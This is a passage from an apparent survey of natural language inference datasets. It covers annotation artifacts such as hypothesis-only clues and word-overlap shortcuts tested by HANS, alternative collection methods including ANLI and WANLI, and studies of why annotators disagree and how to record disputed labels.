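| converted | DPR (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| converted | SPR (properties of people and things in an event) | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| converted | FN+ (paraphrases) | 57.5% | 61.1% |

Reading the hypothesis raised the network's score by at most seven points on datasets where people only judged the pairs, but by 20 points on MultiNLI and 35 on SNLI. This suggests that writing hypotheses to fit a label is a large part of the problem, although two corpora made by nearly the same procedure are a small sample.

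The score on SPR is high for a different reason. Anyone can judge hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" without a premise. By Glickman and Dagan's definition, a hypothesis-only program estimates how likely the hypothesis was before the text appeared, and for some sentences that probability is close to 0 or 1. A good score without the premise is therefore not always a sign of careless writing. In FN+, the clue was bad grammar, because the automatic conversion had produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations," and most of these were labelled as not entailed.

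A poor score without the premise doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either, because some shortcuts depend on both sentences. In this test, SICK's hypotheses alone didn't help predict the labels, but Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which word overlap between the two sentences in a pair was highly predictive of them.

### Shared words as a shortcut

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge." The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't, though it has exactly the same words. A program that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis will get the first pair right for a bad reason and the second one wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether programs trained on MultiNLI do this. They tested for three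 versions of the shortcut, and also counted how often each one works in MultiNLI's training data:

| A program assumes entailment if the hypothesis is... | Example where this fails | MultiNLI pairs where it works | Pairs where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
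| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

For each version of the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, making 30,000 pairs. They chose words that kept every sentence plausible, because otherwise a program could reject "The book read the student" just for being absurd.

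All four programs tested, including ESIM and BERT, answered "entailment" almost every time. They were nearly perfect on pairs where that was correct, but mostly scored below 10 percent on the rest, where guessing would have given 50. BERT, a network first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object swapped places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge."

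The sentences are harder than they look. Crowd workers scored only 76 percent on a sample, though three linguists reached 97 percent. The workers scored about the same on entailed pairs (75 percent) and non-entailed pairs (77 percent), so they weren't using the same shortcut as the programs.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. In other tests BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, but training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that ability. A crowd worker who needs a false or doubtful sentence usually adds something new, such as a negation or a purpose, and seldom rearranges the words of the premise. The RTE-1 annotators had deliberately rearranged words in pairs like the one about Latvia and Turkey, and in that dataset very high word overlap was more often a sign of a false pair.

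When the researchers added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, most of the programs did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on MultiNLI didn't fall. Some of this success came from learning the templates. In one experiment, the added data included passive premises that don't entail their hypotheses but none that do. BERT then mislabelled every pair in which a passive premise does entail the hypothesis, apparently because it had learned that passive premises never entail anything.

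### Better instructions, or less writing

SNLI's instructions didn't warn against these routines, although Wang and Callison-Burch had already told their own workers to avoid negations in contradictions. Would better guidance have prevented the artifacts, or do they come from asking people to write sentences to fit a label?

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, replaced the crowd with 19 professional annotators, gave them regular feedback and discouraged systematic patterns, such as making entailed sentences shorter. In the baseline version, where the annotators filled three empty boxes as in MultiNLI, their hypotheses still contained the familiar clues. Of the 255 hypotheses that contained "never," 231 were contradictions. A program that saw only the hypotheses scored 57.9 percent, about the same as on an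 equally large sample of MultiNLI (56.8 percent). The professionals' hypotheses gave away somewhat less than those in a sample from a single MultiNLI genre, on which the program scored 63.7 percent. This is arguably a fairer comparison because the new premises all came from Wikipedia.

The same team tried changing the task. They also measured how useful each set of 8,500 training pairs was for other purposes, by training RoBERTa on the pairs and then on each of eight other language tasks, a collection called SuperGLUE:

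| What the annotators were given | Hypothesis only | Average on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| (no inference training) | – | 67.3 |
| a sentence and three empty boxes | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| a whole paragraph and three empty boxes | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| boxes already containing the premise, to edit | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| boxes already containing a similar sentence, to edit | 45.1% | 70.3 |

Chance would be 33 percent, so editing the premise removed most of the artifacts. But the open-ended version, which had the most artifacts, was the most useful for training. A fourth change, in which annotators wrote sentences that fit one premise but not a similar one, also gave a lower average (69.2). The order was much the same with another network, XLNet. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the artifacts are a "tolerable side-effect" of the creativity that an empty text box encourages. This defence applies only to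 training data, because a clue that gives away the answer in a test set inflates the score.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, went further and had workers only choose the labels. A program found pairs of similar sentences in news articles or Wikipedia, or paired an English Wikipedia sentence with a machine translation of its foreign-language counterpart. Because labelling was cheaper than writing, the same budget paid for about twice as many pairs.

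Negations no longer indicated contradictions, but shared words became a much stronger clue to the label. Among the automatically paired news sentences, entailed pairs shared 47 percent of their words, compared with 22 percent for contradictions. When workers wrote the news hypotheses, the figures were 24 and 18 percent. Workers also agreed less about the labels of the automatic pairs.

Vania and colleagues judged the experiment a clear failure, and the news results bear this out. RoBERTa averaged 56.6 percent across nine test sets after training on written hypotheses and 52.8 percent after training on automatically paired sentences. The Wikipedia results are less clear. Automatically paired sentences did as well as written hypotheses (53.8 against 53.6 percent), and only the translated pairs did worse (48.7 percent). When the researchers then trained RoBERTa on other tasks, all three sets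 without written hypotheses lowered its scores by about four or five points.

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested guidance most directly, in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* They divided crowd workers into three groups, who wrote hypotheses over five week-long rounds. One group worked with basic instructions like MultiNLI's. For the other two, linguists studied each round's data, then banned the five to seven words that most gave away each label and offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as taking all of a hypothesis's content words from the premise, or none of them. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

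The guidance made the pairs somewhat harder for a model. By the last round, a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 87 percent on the baseline group's pairs and 82 to 84 percent on those of the guided groups. Hypothesis-only accuracy rose less in the guided groups as the data accumulated, but it stayed above chance, and training on the guided data didn't help programs with MultiNLI's other genres or with ANLI. The linguists' time raised the cost of each pair by 31 percent, or by 59 percent with the chatroom, though the chatroom made no measurable difference to the results. The workers attempted the optional challenges in only about a quarter of cases, so stricter rules or larger bonuses might have achieved more.

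These experiments suggest that loose instructions made the artifacts worse but weren't their main cause. Professionals with regular feedback still produced them, and banning words only slowed their growth. Changing what the writer started with reduced them the most. Guidance also lowered agreement, with a kappa of about 0.64 in Parrish and colleagues' guided groups compared with 0.71 in their baseline group. Some of the high agreement on SNLI and MultiNLI may therefore come from the same routines that made their labels easy to guess.

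### Writing against a program

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) still had workers write hypotheses but gave them a reason to avoid obvious sentences. To build the dataset, ANLI, they gave each worker a short passage and a label. The worker wrote a hypothesis and immediately saw how a trained model labelled it. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, other people checked that the worker's label was correct, and the worker earned a bonus. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new pairs and started another round.

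In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it neutral. The worker suspected that the word "believed" caused the error.

The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18 percent in the first round to about 8 percent in the second and 9 percent in the third, which had more varied passages, including some from RTE-5. After training on all three rounds and several older datasets, RoBERTa scored 73.8 percent on the first round's test pairs, 48.9 percent on the second's and 44.4 percent on the third's. A linguist flagged only 3 to 4 percent of sampled pairs as ambiguous or debatable, so bad labels don't explain the low scores.

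ANLI's hypotheses still contained clues to their labels. A version of RoBERTa given only the hypotheses scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 percent on the three rounds, well above chance and, in the last two, almost as high as the version given the full pairs. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how difficult the pairs were. It also means that most of RoBERTa's accuracy on those rounds could have come from the wording of the hypotheses.

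The data may also reflect the faults of particular models more than the task in general, because workers were looking for those models' weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues found that 8,500 pairs sampled from ANLI and the older corpora it builds on were slightly less useful for other tasks than 8,500 from MultiNLI alone.

### Letting a program write

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, had a language model, GPT-3, write the pairs instead of crowd workers. They first looked for MultiNLI pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions had kept changing during training, since earlier work had found that such pairs were good training material and contained fewer artifacts. For each one, they found four others that seemed to require similar reasoning, then showed GPT-3 all five and asked for more of the same kind. For example, a MultiNLI pair that restates a 5 percent chance of having no defects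 as a 95 percent chance of having one led to the new pair "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

A filter kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions seemed least stable. Two crowd workers then labelled each pair and could revise or reject it. The researchers asked for minimal revisions because they feared that too much freedom would bring the artifacts back. Workers had revised only 3.5 percent of the 107,885 pairs in the final dataset.

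Training on WANLI instead of MultiNLI, which is four times as large, improved results on all eight outside test sets that Liu and colleagues tried, including gains of 11 percent on HANS and 9 percent on ANLI. This is the clearest success among the alternatives to crowd writing. But the method changed the writer, the choice of examples and the balance of labels together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. It still depended on people's writing, because GPT-3 imitated sentences written by MultiNLI's workers. Agreement was lower again, with a kappa of 0.60 on pairs that neither worker revised.

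### Expert data and later models

The expert-made sets also had shortcuts, despite careful annotators and several rounds of filtering. Poliak reports that MacCartney tested the first three PASCAL challenges with a simple program based on individual words and found RTE-2 about 4 percent easier than RTE-1, and RTE-3 about 9 percent easier. Other researchers showed that sentence structure alone was a strong clue in some of the sets. But none of the ten datasets in the 2018 hypothesis-only comparison came from PASCAL, and programs had far less opportunity to learn such patterns from the small PASCAL training sets than from SNLI.

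Later models closed much of the gap on the hard pairs. In Nie and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa scored 84.7 percent on SNLI's hard subset, twelve points more than DIIN, and 92.6 percent on the full test set. ANLI's training data added almost nothing to the hard-subset score, since RoBERTa reached 84.5 percent without it. The gain over DIIN probably came from pretraining on unlabelled text.

By late 2024, general-purpose language models could do the task after seeing a few worked examples, without special training on inference data. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six such models from the Llama and Mistral families. None scored above 70 percent on the third round of ANLI, though the best scored far above RoBERTa's 44.4. They did substantially better on HANS, SNLI and MultiNLI. These models lacked the further training that turns a language model into an assistant,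 and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the 70 percent figure describes only the best open models of 2024. The researchers also read 40 of the MultiNLI answers that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, got wrong, and found in every case some ambiguity that could lead people to choose different labels.

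## How much annotators disagree, and why

Madaan and colleagues found some ambiguity in all 40 of the MultiNLI mistakes they read. Five votes per pair are too few to show how many pairs have more than one defensible label, because a three-to-two split could come from a careless worker, an unlucky sample from a population that nearly all agrees, or a population that is divided. Since 2019, several groups have collected far more judgments per pair or asked annotators for their reasons.

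### Fifty ratings for each pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets: RTE-2, SNLI, MultiNLI, JOCI and DNC. They used only pairs in which both sentences had 20 words or fewer, which excluded RTE-2's longer texts. DNC's hypotheses test particular features of language, and most were made from templates.

Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk rated each pair by moving a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true." The researchers kept the instructions short because they wanted to know how people draw inferences without being told which ones count. They explained the scale with a premise about a woman standing on a beach with her feet in the water. "The woman is outside" belongs at the far right and "The woman is in her living room" at the far left. "The woman has brown hair" belongs in the middle, because the premise gives no information about her hair.

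Some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle, so the researchers rescaled each worker's ratings to the same average and spread. They also removed 14 workers whose ratings had little in common with anyone else's and 37 who had given too few. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If a pair has one right answer and people miss it by random amounts, their ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer. A difficult pair would have a wider curve, but still only one peak. The alternative is a mixture of several curves:

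$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $x$ is a rating, and each of the $K$ curves has its own center $\mu_k$, spread $\sigma_k$ and weight $w_k$, the share of ratings it accounts for. A researcher can always fit existing ratings more closely by adding curves, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted a single curve and a mixture to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the ten. Extra curves that had only captured noise would make the predictions worse.

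One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20 percent of pairs the mixture included a second curve with a weight above 0.2, so at least a fifth of the raters seemed to hold a different opinion from the rest. Pairs rarely had more than two sizeable groups of raters. Mixtures with extra curves often predicted the held-out ratings better than the single curve did, and hardly ever worse. The answer to one divided pair depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and the answer to another on whether "confess that" commits the writer to the truth of what follows.

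The test shows that much of the disagreement is systematic, but it doesn't show that both groups are right. If a fifth of the workers misread a pair in the same way, their mistake would also form a peak. Some workers may also have used the slider differently. The example about brown hair puts unsupported hypotheses in the middle, but workers were asked how likely the hypothesis was, so one who thought an unmentioned detail improbable could reasonably move the slider left.

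Another objection is that people disagree because isolated sentences leave out context. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and made a hypothesis from each by replacing one word with a related one, such as its opposite or a broader term. Raters saw either the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph and the altered sentence.

| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | How much better the mixture predicted held-out ratings |
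|---|---|---|
| two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| a paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

(The last column gives the difference in log likelihood.)

Raters disagreed more when they had more context. Those who saw only "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one may or may not involve the other. When raters read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group moved toward contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. The researchers suggest that single words bring to mind a standard interpretation, while a paragraph gives people more information, which they reason about in different ways.

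They call this experiment exploratory because a paragraph takes more effort to read and tired raters make more mistakes. Random mistakes would increase the variance without creating separate groups, so the last column is the better evidence. It shows no significant difference between sentences and paragraphs. The safest conclusion is that more context didn't help, though a sentence chosen to settle the specific point in doubt still might.

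### When the crowd and the experts differ

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also divided the slider into three equal parts, treated them as contradiction, neutral and entailment, and compared the new majority with each dataset's own label:

| Dataset | New majority matches the original label |
|---|---|
| SNLI | 79.0% |
| DNC | 78.0% |
| MultiNLI | 70.7% |
| RTE-2 | 69.0% |
| JOCI | 65.1% |

Ratings varied least on RTE-2 and most on JOCI, although the differences were small. Crowd workers agreed with each other fairly well on RTE-2, but their answer differed from the experts' nearly a third of the time, giving RTE-2 one of the lowest rates of agreement with the original labels. This is odd because experts had agreed on all of RTE-2's labels, whereas nobody had checked most of the training labels in SNLI and MultiNLI.

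Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself. Any rating in the right-hand third of the slider counts as entailment, so a hypothesis that raters considered merely probable could get that label, while RTE-2's guidelines were stricter. RTE-2's annotators also answered only yes or no, so someone must have later divided the "no" pairs into neutral and contradiction. If the crowd chose contradiction for a pair marked neutral, that counts as a mismatch even though both would have been "no" in RTE-2. With about 100 pairs per dataset, the 69 percent figure could also be off by nine points in either direction, so the difference between RTE-2 and SNLI could be chance.

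Still, even 78 percent would be far below the 95 percent that Bos and Markert reached when they relabelled the RTE-1 test set. Bos and Markert were specialists who knew what the challenge was for, while Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's workers were given three examples and answered with a slider. Most likely, each group had a fairly consistent standard, but the two standards differed. If so, high agreement within a group is weak evidence that people outside it would choose the same labels.

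### A hundred votes for each pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual three labels so that they could compare new votes with old ones. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI, and also covers a related task about explaining how a story ended. From SNLI and MultiNLI, they chose development pairs on which exactly three of the original five votes had matched, so these pairs are more disputed than typical ones.

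The researchers screened workers using pairs on which more than 95 percent of 50 earlier workers had chosen the same label. They couldn't identify careless workers by their disagreement with others, since disagreement was what they wanted to measure. Newcomers had to get five of the screening pairs right and then pass a practice round. About 40 percent of applicants failed the entry test. For those admitted, about one pair in ten was a hidden test, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 75 percent had to stop. This screening removes people who click at random, but it could also remove a few who apply an unusual standard consistently.

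The new majority differed from the old one for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. The changed pairs make up only 3.8 percent of the full SNLI development set and 5.1 percent of the full MultiNLI one, but these are minimum figures because nobody collected 100 votes for the remaining pairs.

| Premise, shortened | Hypothesis | Original five votes | New hundred votes |
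|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | entailment 3, neutral 2 | neutral 93, entailment 7 |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols. | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols. | neutral 3, entailment 2 | entailment 94, neutral 5, contradiction 1 |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | entailment 3, neutral 2 | entailment 50, neutral 50 |

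People hardly disagree about the headphones or the pistols, so the original votes were misleading. If 93 percent of workers would choose neutral, five workers chosen at random would produce a majority for entailment about three times in a thousand. That is rare, but each development set has 10,000 pairs, and selecting the pairs that split three to two picks out these chance results. For the parachute, more votes confirm that people are evenly divided.

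Nie and colleagues also asked a separate group of workers for another 100 labels for each of 200 pairs sampled from each dataset. The two groups divided their votes in very similar proportions. On a distance measure that runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1, they were 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 on MultiNLI, while an even split among the three labels was 0.38 and 0.30 away from the actual votes. But the two groups' majority labels matched on only 94 percent of the SNLI pairs and 86 percent of the MultiNLI pairs, because even with 100 votes, the winner of a close vote can depend on who takes part.

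### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out what divides people, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs and another 60 for which the original votes had produced no majority. They sorted the likely causes into ten categories and three broader classes:

| Class | Causes | Example | Votes: entailment / neutral / contradiction | Share of pairs |
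|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | word meanings, implicatures, presuppositions, merely probable inferences, typos and fragments | A speaker admits that something is absurd, and Sir James nods. / Sir James finds it absurd. | 63 / 35 / 2 | 70% |
| Missing guidelines | whether the sentences are about the same person or event, what time they refer to, hypotheses that are questions | Nur Jahan, Jahangir's wife, built this for her father, a Mughal prime minister. / Jahangir served as Mughal prime minister. | 24 / 45 / 31 | 24% |
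| Annotator habits | overlooking small additions, accepting hypotheses that repeat the premise's words | In the mouths of the white townsfolk, it sounds convincing. / The white townsfolk think it sounds convincing. | 68 / 27 / 5 | 13% |

(The examples are shortened or reworded. The shares are of the 499 pairs for which the researchers found a cause, and they add up to more than 100 percent because some pairs have causes in two classes.)

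A nod usually means agreement, so a reader who assumes it does here chooses entailment, while a stricter reader chooses neutral because Sir James might have nodded for another reason. In the Nur Jahan example, the answer is contradiction if both sentences are about the same prime minister, but neutral if her father and her husband could both have held the office. The 24 workers who chose entailment may have recognized the names without checking who had held the post. In the last example, the townsfolk may make something sound convincing without believing it.

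Gaps in the guidelines contributed to disagreement on 24 percent of the pairs and were the only cause on 18 percent. On these figures, defining the task more tightly in the instructions would leave most of the disagreement in place.

But that estimate depends on how Jiang and de Marneffe defined their classes. They count the most common cause, an inference that is probable but not certain, as unclear meaning. It affects 37 percent of pairs, and PASCAL's guidelines addressed it by instructing annotators to accept very probable hypotheses. Test makers could also write rules about implicatures, as Zaenen and colleagues wanted, and the PASCAL rule that every part of a hypothesis must follow from the text covers small additions. About a third of the pairs involve an uncertain word meaning or garbled text, which general rules can do little about. A written rule could address every cause the researchers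 found in the other two thirds.

Two thirds is a very generous upper limit, because people may apply the same rule differently. Annotators who accept very probable inferences still have to decide whether a nod makes agreement very probable. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis gave three experts a strict standard and got a kappa of 0.21. Requiring logical certainty would settle the pair about Sir James, but would also exclude many of the everyday inferences the task was supposed to cover.

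Annotators may still agree when an item contains a possible cause of disagreement, such as added information in the hypothesis. When a hypothesis added "said the report" to a statement about empty hospital beds, 97 of 100 workers still chose entailment. When another added "all year round" to a statement about hiring windsurfing equipment, 93 chose neutral. Jiang and de Marneffe think readers overlook an addition more easily when it is a side remark than when it changes the main claim.

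They also point out that the same split in votes can have different causes. For the pair about Sir James, each reader may be fairly but not completely sure that he agrees, and the 63 votes for entailment may reflect that shared uncertainty. For a pair with two possible readings, voters may each be certain but have different readings in mind. Linguists who have only the sentences and the vote totals can't tell which cause produced the split.

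### Asking annotators for their reasons

Earlier collections of explanations often asked people to justify a label that someone else had chosen. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, instead had annotators explain their own labels. For their dataset, LiveNLI, 48 native English speakers labelled MultiNLI pairs, explained their choices and highlighted the words that mattered most. The dataset has at least ten explanations for each of its 122 pairs, 110 of which Jiang and de Marneffe had already analyzed.

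The annotators' reasons broadly resembled the linguists' categories but often didn't match them on individual pairs. When one of the researchers sorted the reasons into these categories, agreement with the earlier analysis was only 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The two linguists in the earlier study had reached 0.69 with each other.

The explanations also revealed a cause of disagreement that the linguists had missed, which is that annotators sometimes judged different claims within the same hypothesis. In one example, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. Some annotators considered whether the following is large, and one objected that "most"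 could mean two pundits out of three. Others took the size for granted and considered whether his stance on air strikes was the reason for the following.

Jiang and colleagues found this in 28 of the 122 pairs, and replaced both categories of annotator habits with it. Annotators who seemed careless about an added detail may therefore have been deciding which part of the sentence matters. Under PASCAL's rule that every part must follow, they would have had to check both claims.

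Annotators also chose the same label for different reasons. In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead plants probably loves the season when everything is alive. A third chose neutral because the speaker might also complain about the heat. The researchers found very different reasons for the same label in 16 pairs, or 13 percent.

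In LiveNLI, labels varied even for 12 MultiNLI pairs on which all five original votes had matched, and the annotators gave legitimate reasons for the new labels. But the two tasks differed in two ways that both make variation more likely. MultiNLI's workers had looked for sentences that were "definitely correct," while LiveNLI's judged whether a statement was "most likely to be true" and could choose several labels.

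Only six clear misreadings were evident in the explanations, across three pairs, though an annotator can misread a sentence without the explanation showing it.

### Telling errors from variation

Written reasons let researchers check a label without assuming that the majority is right. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used them to separate errors from human label variation, meaning disagreement for valid reasons. Four annotators (one of the researchers and several master's students in computational linguistics) labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs. They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence to justify each, producing 1,933 explanations.

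At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations without names attached, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had chosen it for that pair rejected their own explanation, regardless of what the other annotators thought.

In one pair, the premise is that missionaries in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand." No speaker appears in either sentence, so the explanation may have been meant for another pair. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected this explanation.

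A pair about newspaper inserts is less clear. The premise is that the inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the price in the text is in cents, not dollars, but rejected that explanation in the second round, presumably after realizing that a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, but the label is still an error under the researchers' definition.

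| Labels counted | Different labels, all pairs | Average per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| all labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| those an author still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| those at least two of the other three accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The authors judged 129 of the 878 labels (15 percent) to be errors. Removing them eliminated about a third of the labels beyond the first for each pair, so most of the variation remained. Agreement rose after the removal, but some of that rise is automatic, because fewer labels leave less to disagree about.

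A label that few people choose isn't necessarily wrong. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes in ChaosNLI, only 35 were errors by Weber-Genzel et al.'s definition. The other annotators' judgments of the explanations were a better guide, but even among the 100 labels those annotators supported least, only 47 were errors.

The self-check is a sensible way to find slips, but it measures whether annotators changed their minds, which doesn't always show whether they were wrong. They saw everyone's explanations in the second round, so a good argument or social pressure could have swayed them. The check also misses mistakes that come from misunderstanding the instructions, because the annotator will keep defending them.

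### Personal habits of reasoning

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, compared the kinds of reasons in LiveNLI and VariErr, using eight categories from *LiTEx* (2025), a study of the different reasons people have for choosing the same label. Six of the categories cover reasons based on the text, such as a detail the premise doesn't mention. The other two cover factual knowledge and inferences from knowledge of the world. *LiTEx* also found that highlighted words are not enough to identify an annotator's reasoning, because annotators can highlight the same words and give different explanations, or highlight different words and give the same explanation.

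Both datasets include a pair about an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. These are the answers of three LiveNLI annotators:

| Label | Reason | Category |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | Nothing shows whether the hunches were plausible. | not mentioned |
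| contradiction | The text doesn't state that they were unrealistic. | not mentioned |
| contradiction | The author gave evidence, so they were probably realistic. | inference from world knowledge |

The first two annotators noticed the same gap in the text but chose different labels. The second seems to have treated a lack of support as a conflict, which clearer instructions might have prevented. The third chose the same label as the second for a different reason.

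Annotators often chose the same label for different reasons. Hong and colleagues took the premise-hypothesis pairs that four annotators had all labelled the same way and compared the annotators' explanations two at a time. Both explanations fell into the same category 76 percent of the time in VariErr and 62 percent of the time in LiveNLI. Annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label. This is partly due to how the categories are defined, since someone who objects that the premise doesn't mention a detail will nearly always answer neutral.

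Individual annotators also had consistent preferences across pairs. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54 percent of explanations, compared with 20 and 16 percent for two others who labelled the same pairs. In VariErr, annotators' shares of neutral labels ranged from 44 to almost 60 percent. These comparisons involve only four people in each dataset, so they show that such habits exist but not how they are distributed in the population.

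In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) estimated how much errors in VariErr depend on the pairs and how much on the annotators, using a statistical model that gives each pair and each annotator its own effect on the chance of an error. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the chance varied more between pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they used VariErr's definition, which counts an error when annotators reject their own explanations, the chance varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between pairs (0.05).

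If some annotators withdraw their labels much more readily than others, VariErr's error figure of 15 percent depends heavily on which four people did the annotation. Chew and colleagues also found that annotators withdrew labels slightly less often on ambiguous pairs, where they disagreed most with one another. The annotators seem to have considered their own readings coherent even when others didn't share them.

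Chew and colleagues then modelled whether one annotator would accept another's explanation. Acceptance depended on how strict the judge was (1.08), on the sentence pair (0.97) and, less strongly, on the particular combination of writer and judge (0.48). They conclude that the disagreement in VariErr fits stable individual interpretations better than accidental departures from a single truth.

The evidence for this is mixed. Differences between the sentence pairs were nearly as large as those between judges, and a strict judge doesn't necessarily understand the sentences differently. The combinations also include annotators judging their own explanations, which they may have judged more leniently. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people can agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences. They also warn that such a model's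 effects can be hard to separate when a dataset has few annotators, and VariErr has only four.

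## Whether to discard disagreement, average it or keep it

Dataset builders have to decide what to do with pairs that divide their annotators. In one MultiNLI pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's," and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best." The hypothesis follows if those were the only two campaigns, but the speaker may have known of others. The pair is labelled neutral in MultiNLI, but Madaan and colleagues point out that of the 100 votes later collected for ChaosNLI, 66 were for entailment, 32 for neutral and 2 for contradiction.

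Researchers have at least six ways to record such a pair:

| Treatment | What the dataset would contain |
|---|---|
| drop disputed pairs | nothing |
| take a majority vote | entailment |
| record one probability | a number, such as 85% |
| keep the distribution | entailment 66%, neutral 32%, contradiction 2% |
| allow several labels | entailment and neutral |
| rewrite the ambiguous sentence | "...better than Bob's campaign" (entailment) and "...better than every other campaign" (neutral) |

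(The 85 percent and the two rewritten hypotheses are only illustrations.)

### Dropping the pair or taking a vote

The RTE-1 organizers dropped the pairs on which two judges disagreed, which left a smaller dataset with one label per pair. The main argument for this is that a test needs right answers. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that test labels should be "reliably correct" and describe three ways they can fail. An annotator may be careless, the guidelines may leave the answer open, or annotators may have good reasons to understand the text differently. For example, most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

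Bowman and Dahl think extra judgments can mostly fix carelessness and trial runs can mostly fix unclear guidelines. For legitimate disagreements, they say the options are to discard the pairs, which is simplest, or to record how people voted, depending on what the benchmark is for.

A filter with two judges lets many disputed pairs through. Two of ChaosNLI's voters picked at random would agree on the Liddy pair 54 percent of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases both would choose neutral. A filter that required three judges to agree would still keep the pair 32 percent of the time. A stricter filter removes more disputed pairs, but then the test no longer shows how a program handles sentences that people read differently.

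A majority vote keeps the pair and needs only a few judgments. SNLI and MultiNLI accepted any label that got at least three of five votes. Five annotators chosen at random would give the Liddy pair a majority for entailment 78 percent of the time and a majority for neutral 19 percent of the time, so MultiNLI's label is not very surprising.

Voting can also make programs look better than people. Bowman and Dahl point out that a program can learn from the training data which answer people usually give, while a human test-taker gives their own judgment. On the Liddy pair, a person picked at random matches the majority 66 percent of the time, but a program that always predicts the majority answer is marked right even if it understands the sentences no better.

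Disputed pairs also account for many of the errors that programs still make. Nie and colleagues grouped ChaosNLI's pairs by how much the hundred voters agreed. The best programs of 2020 were right on about 90 percent of pairs with the highest agreement and about 50 percent of those with the lowest. Nie and colleagues therefore questioned whether comparing programs by their accuracy on the disputed pairs was useful.

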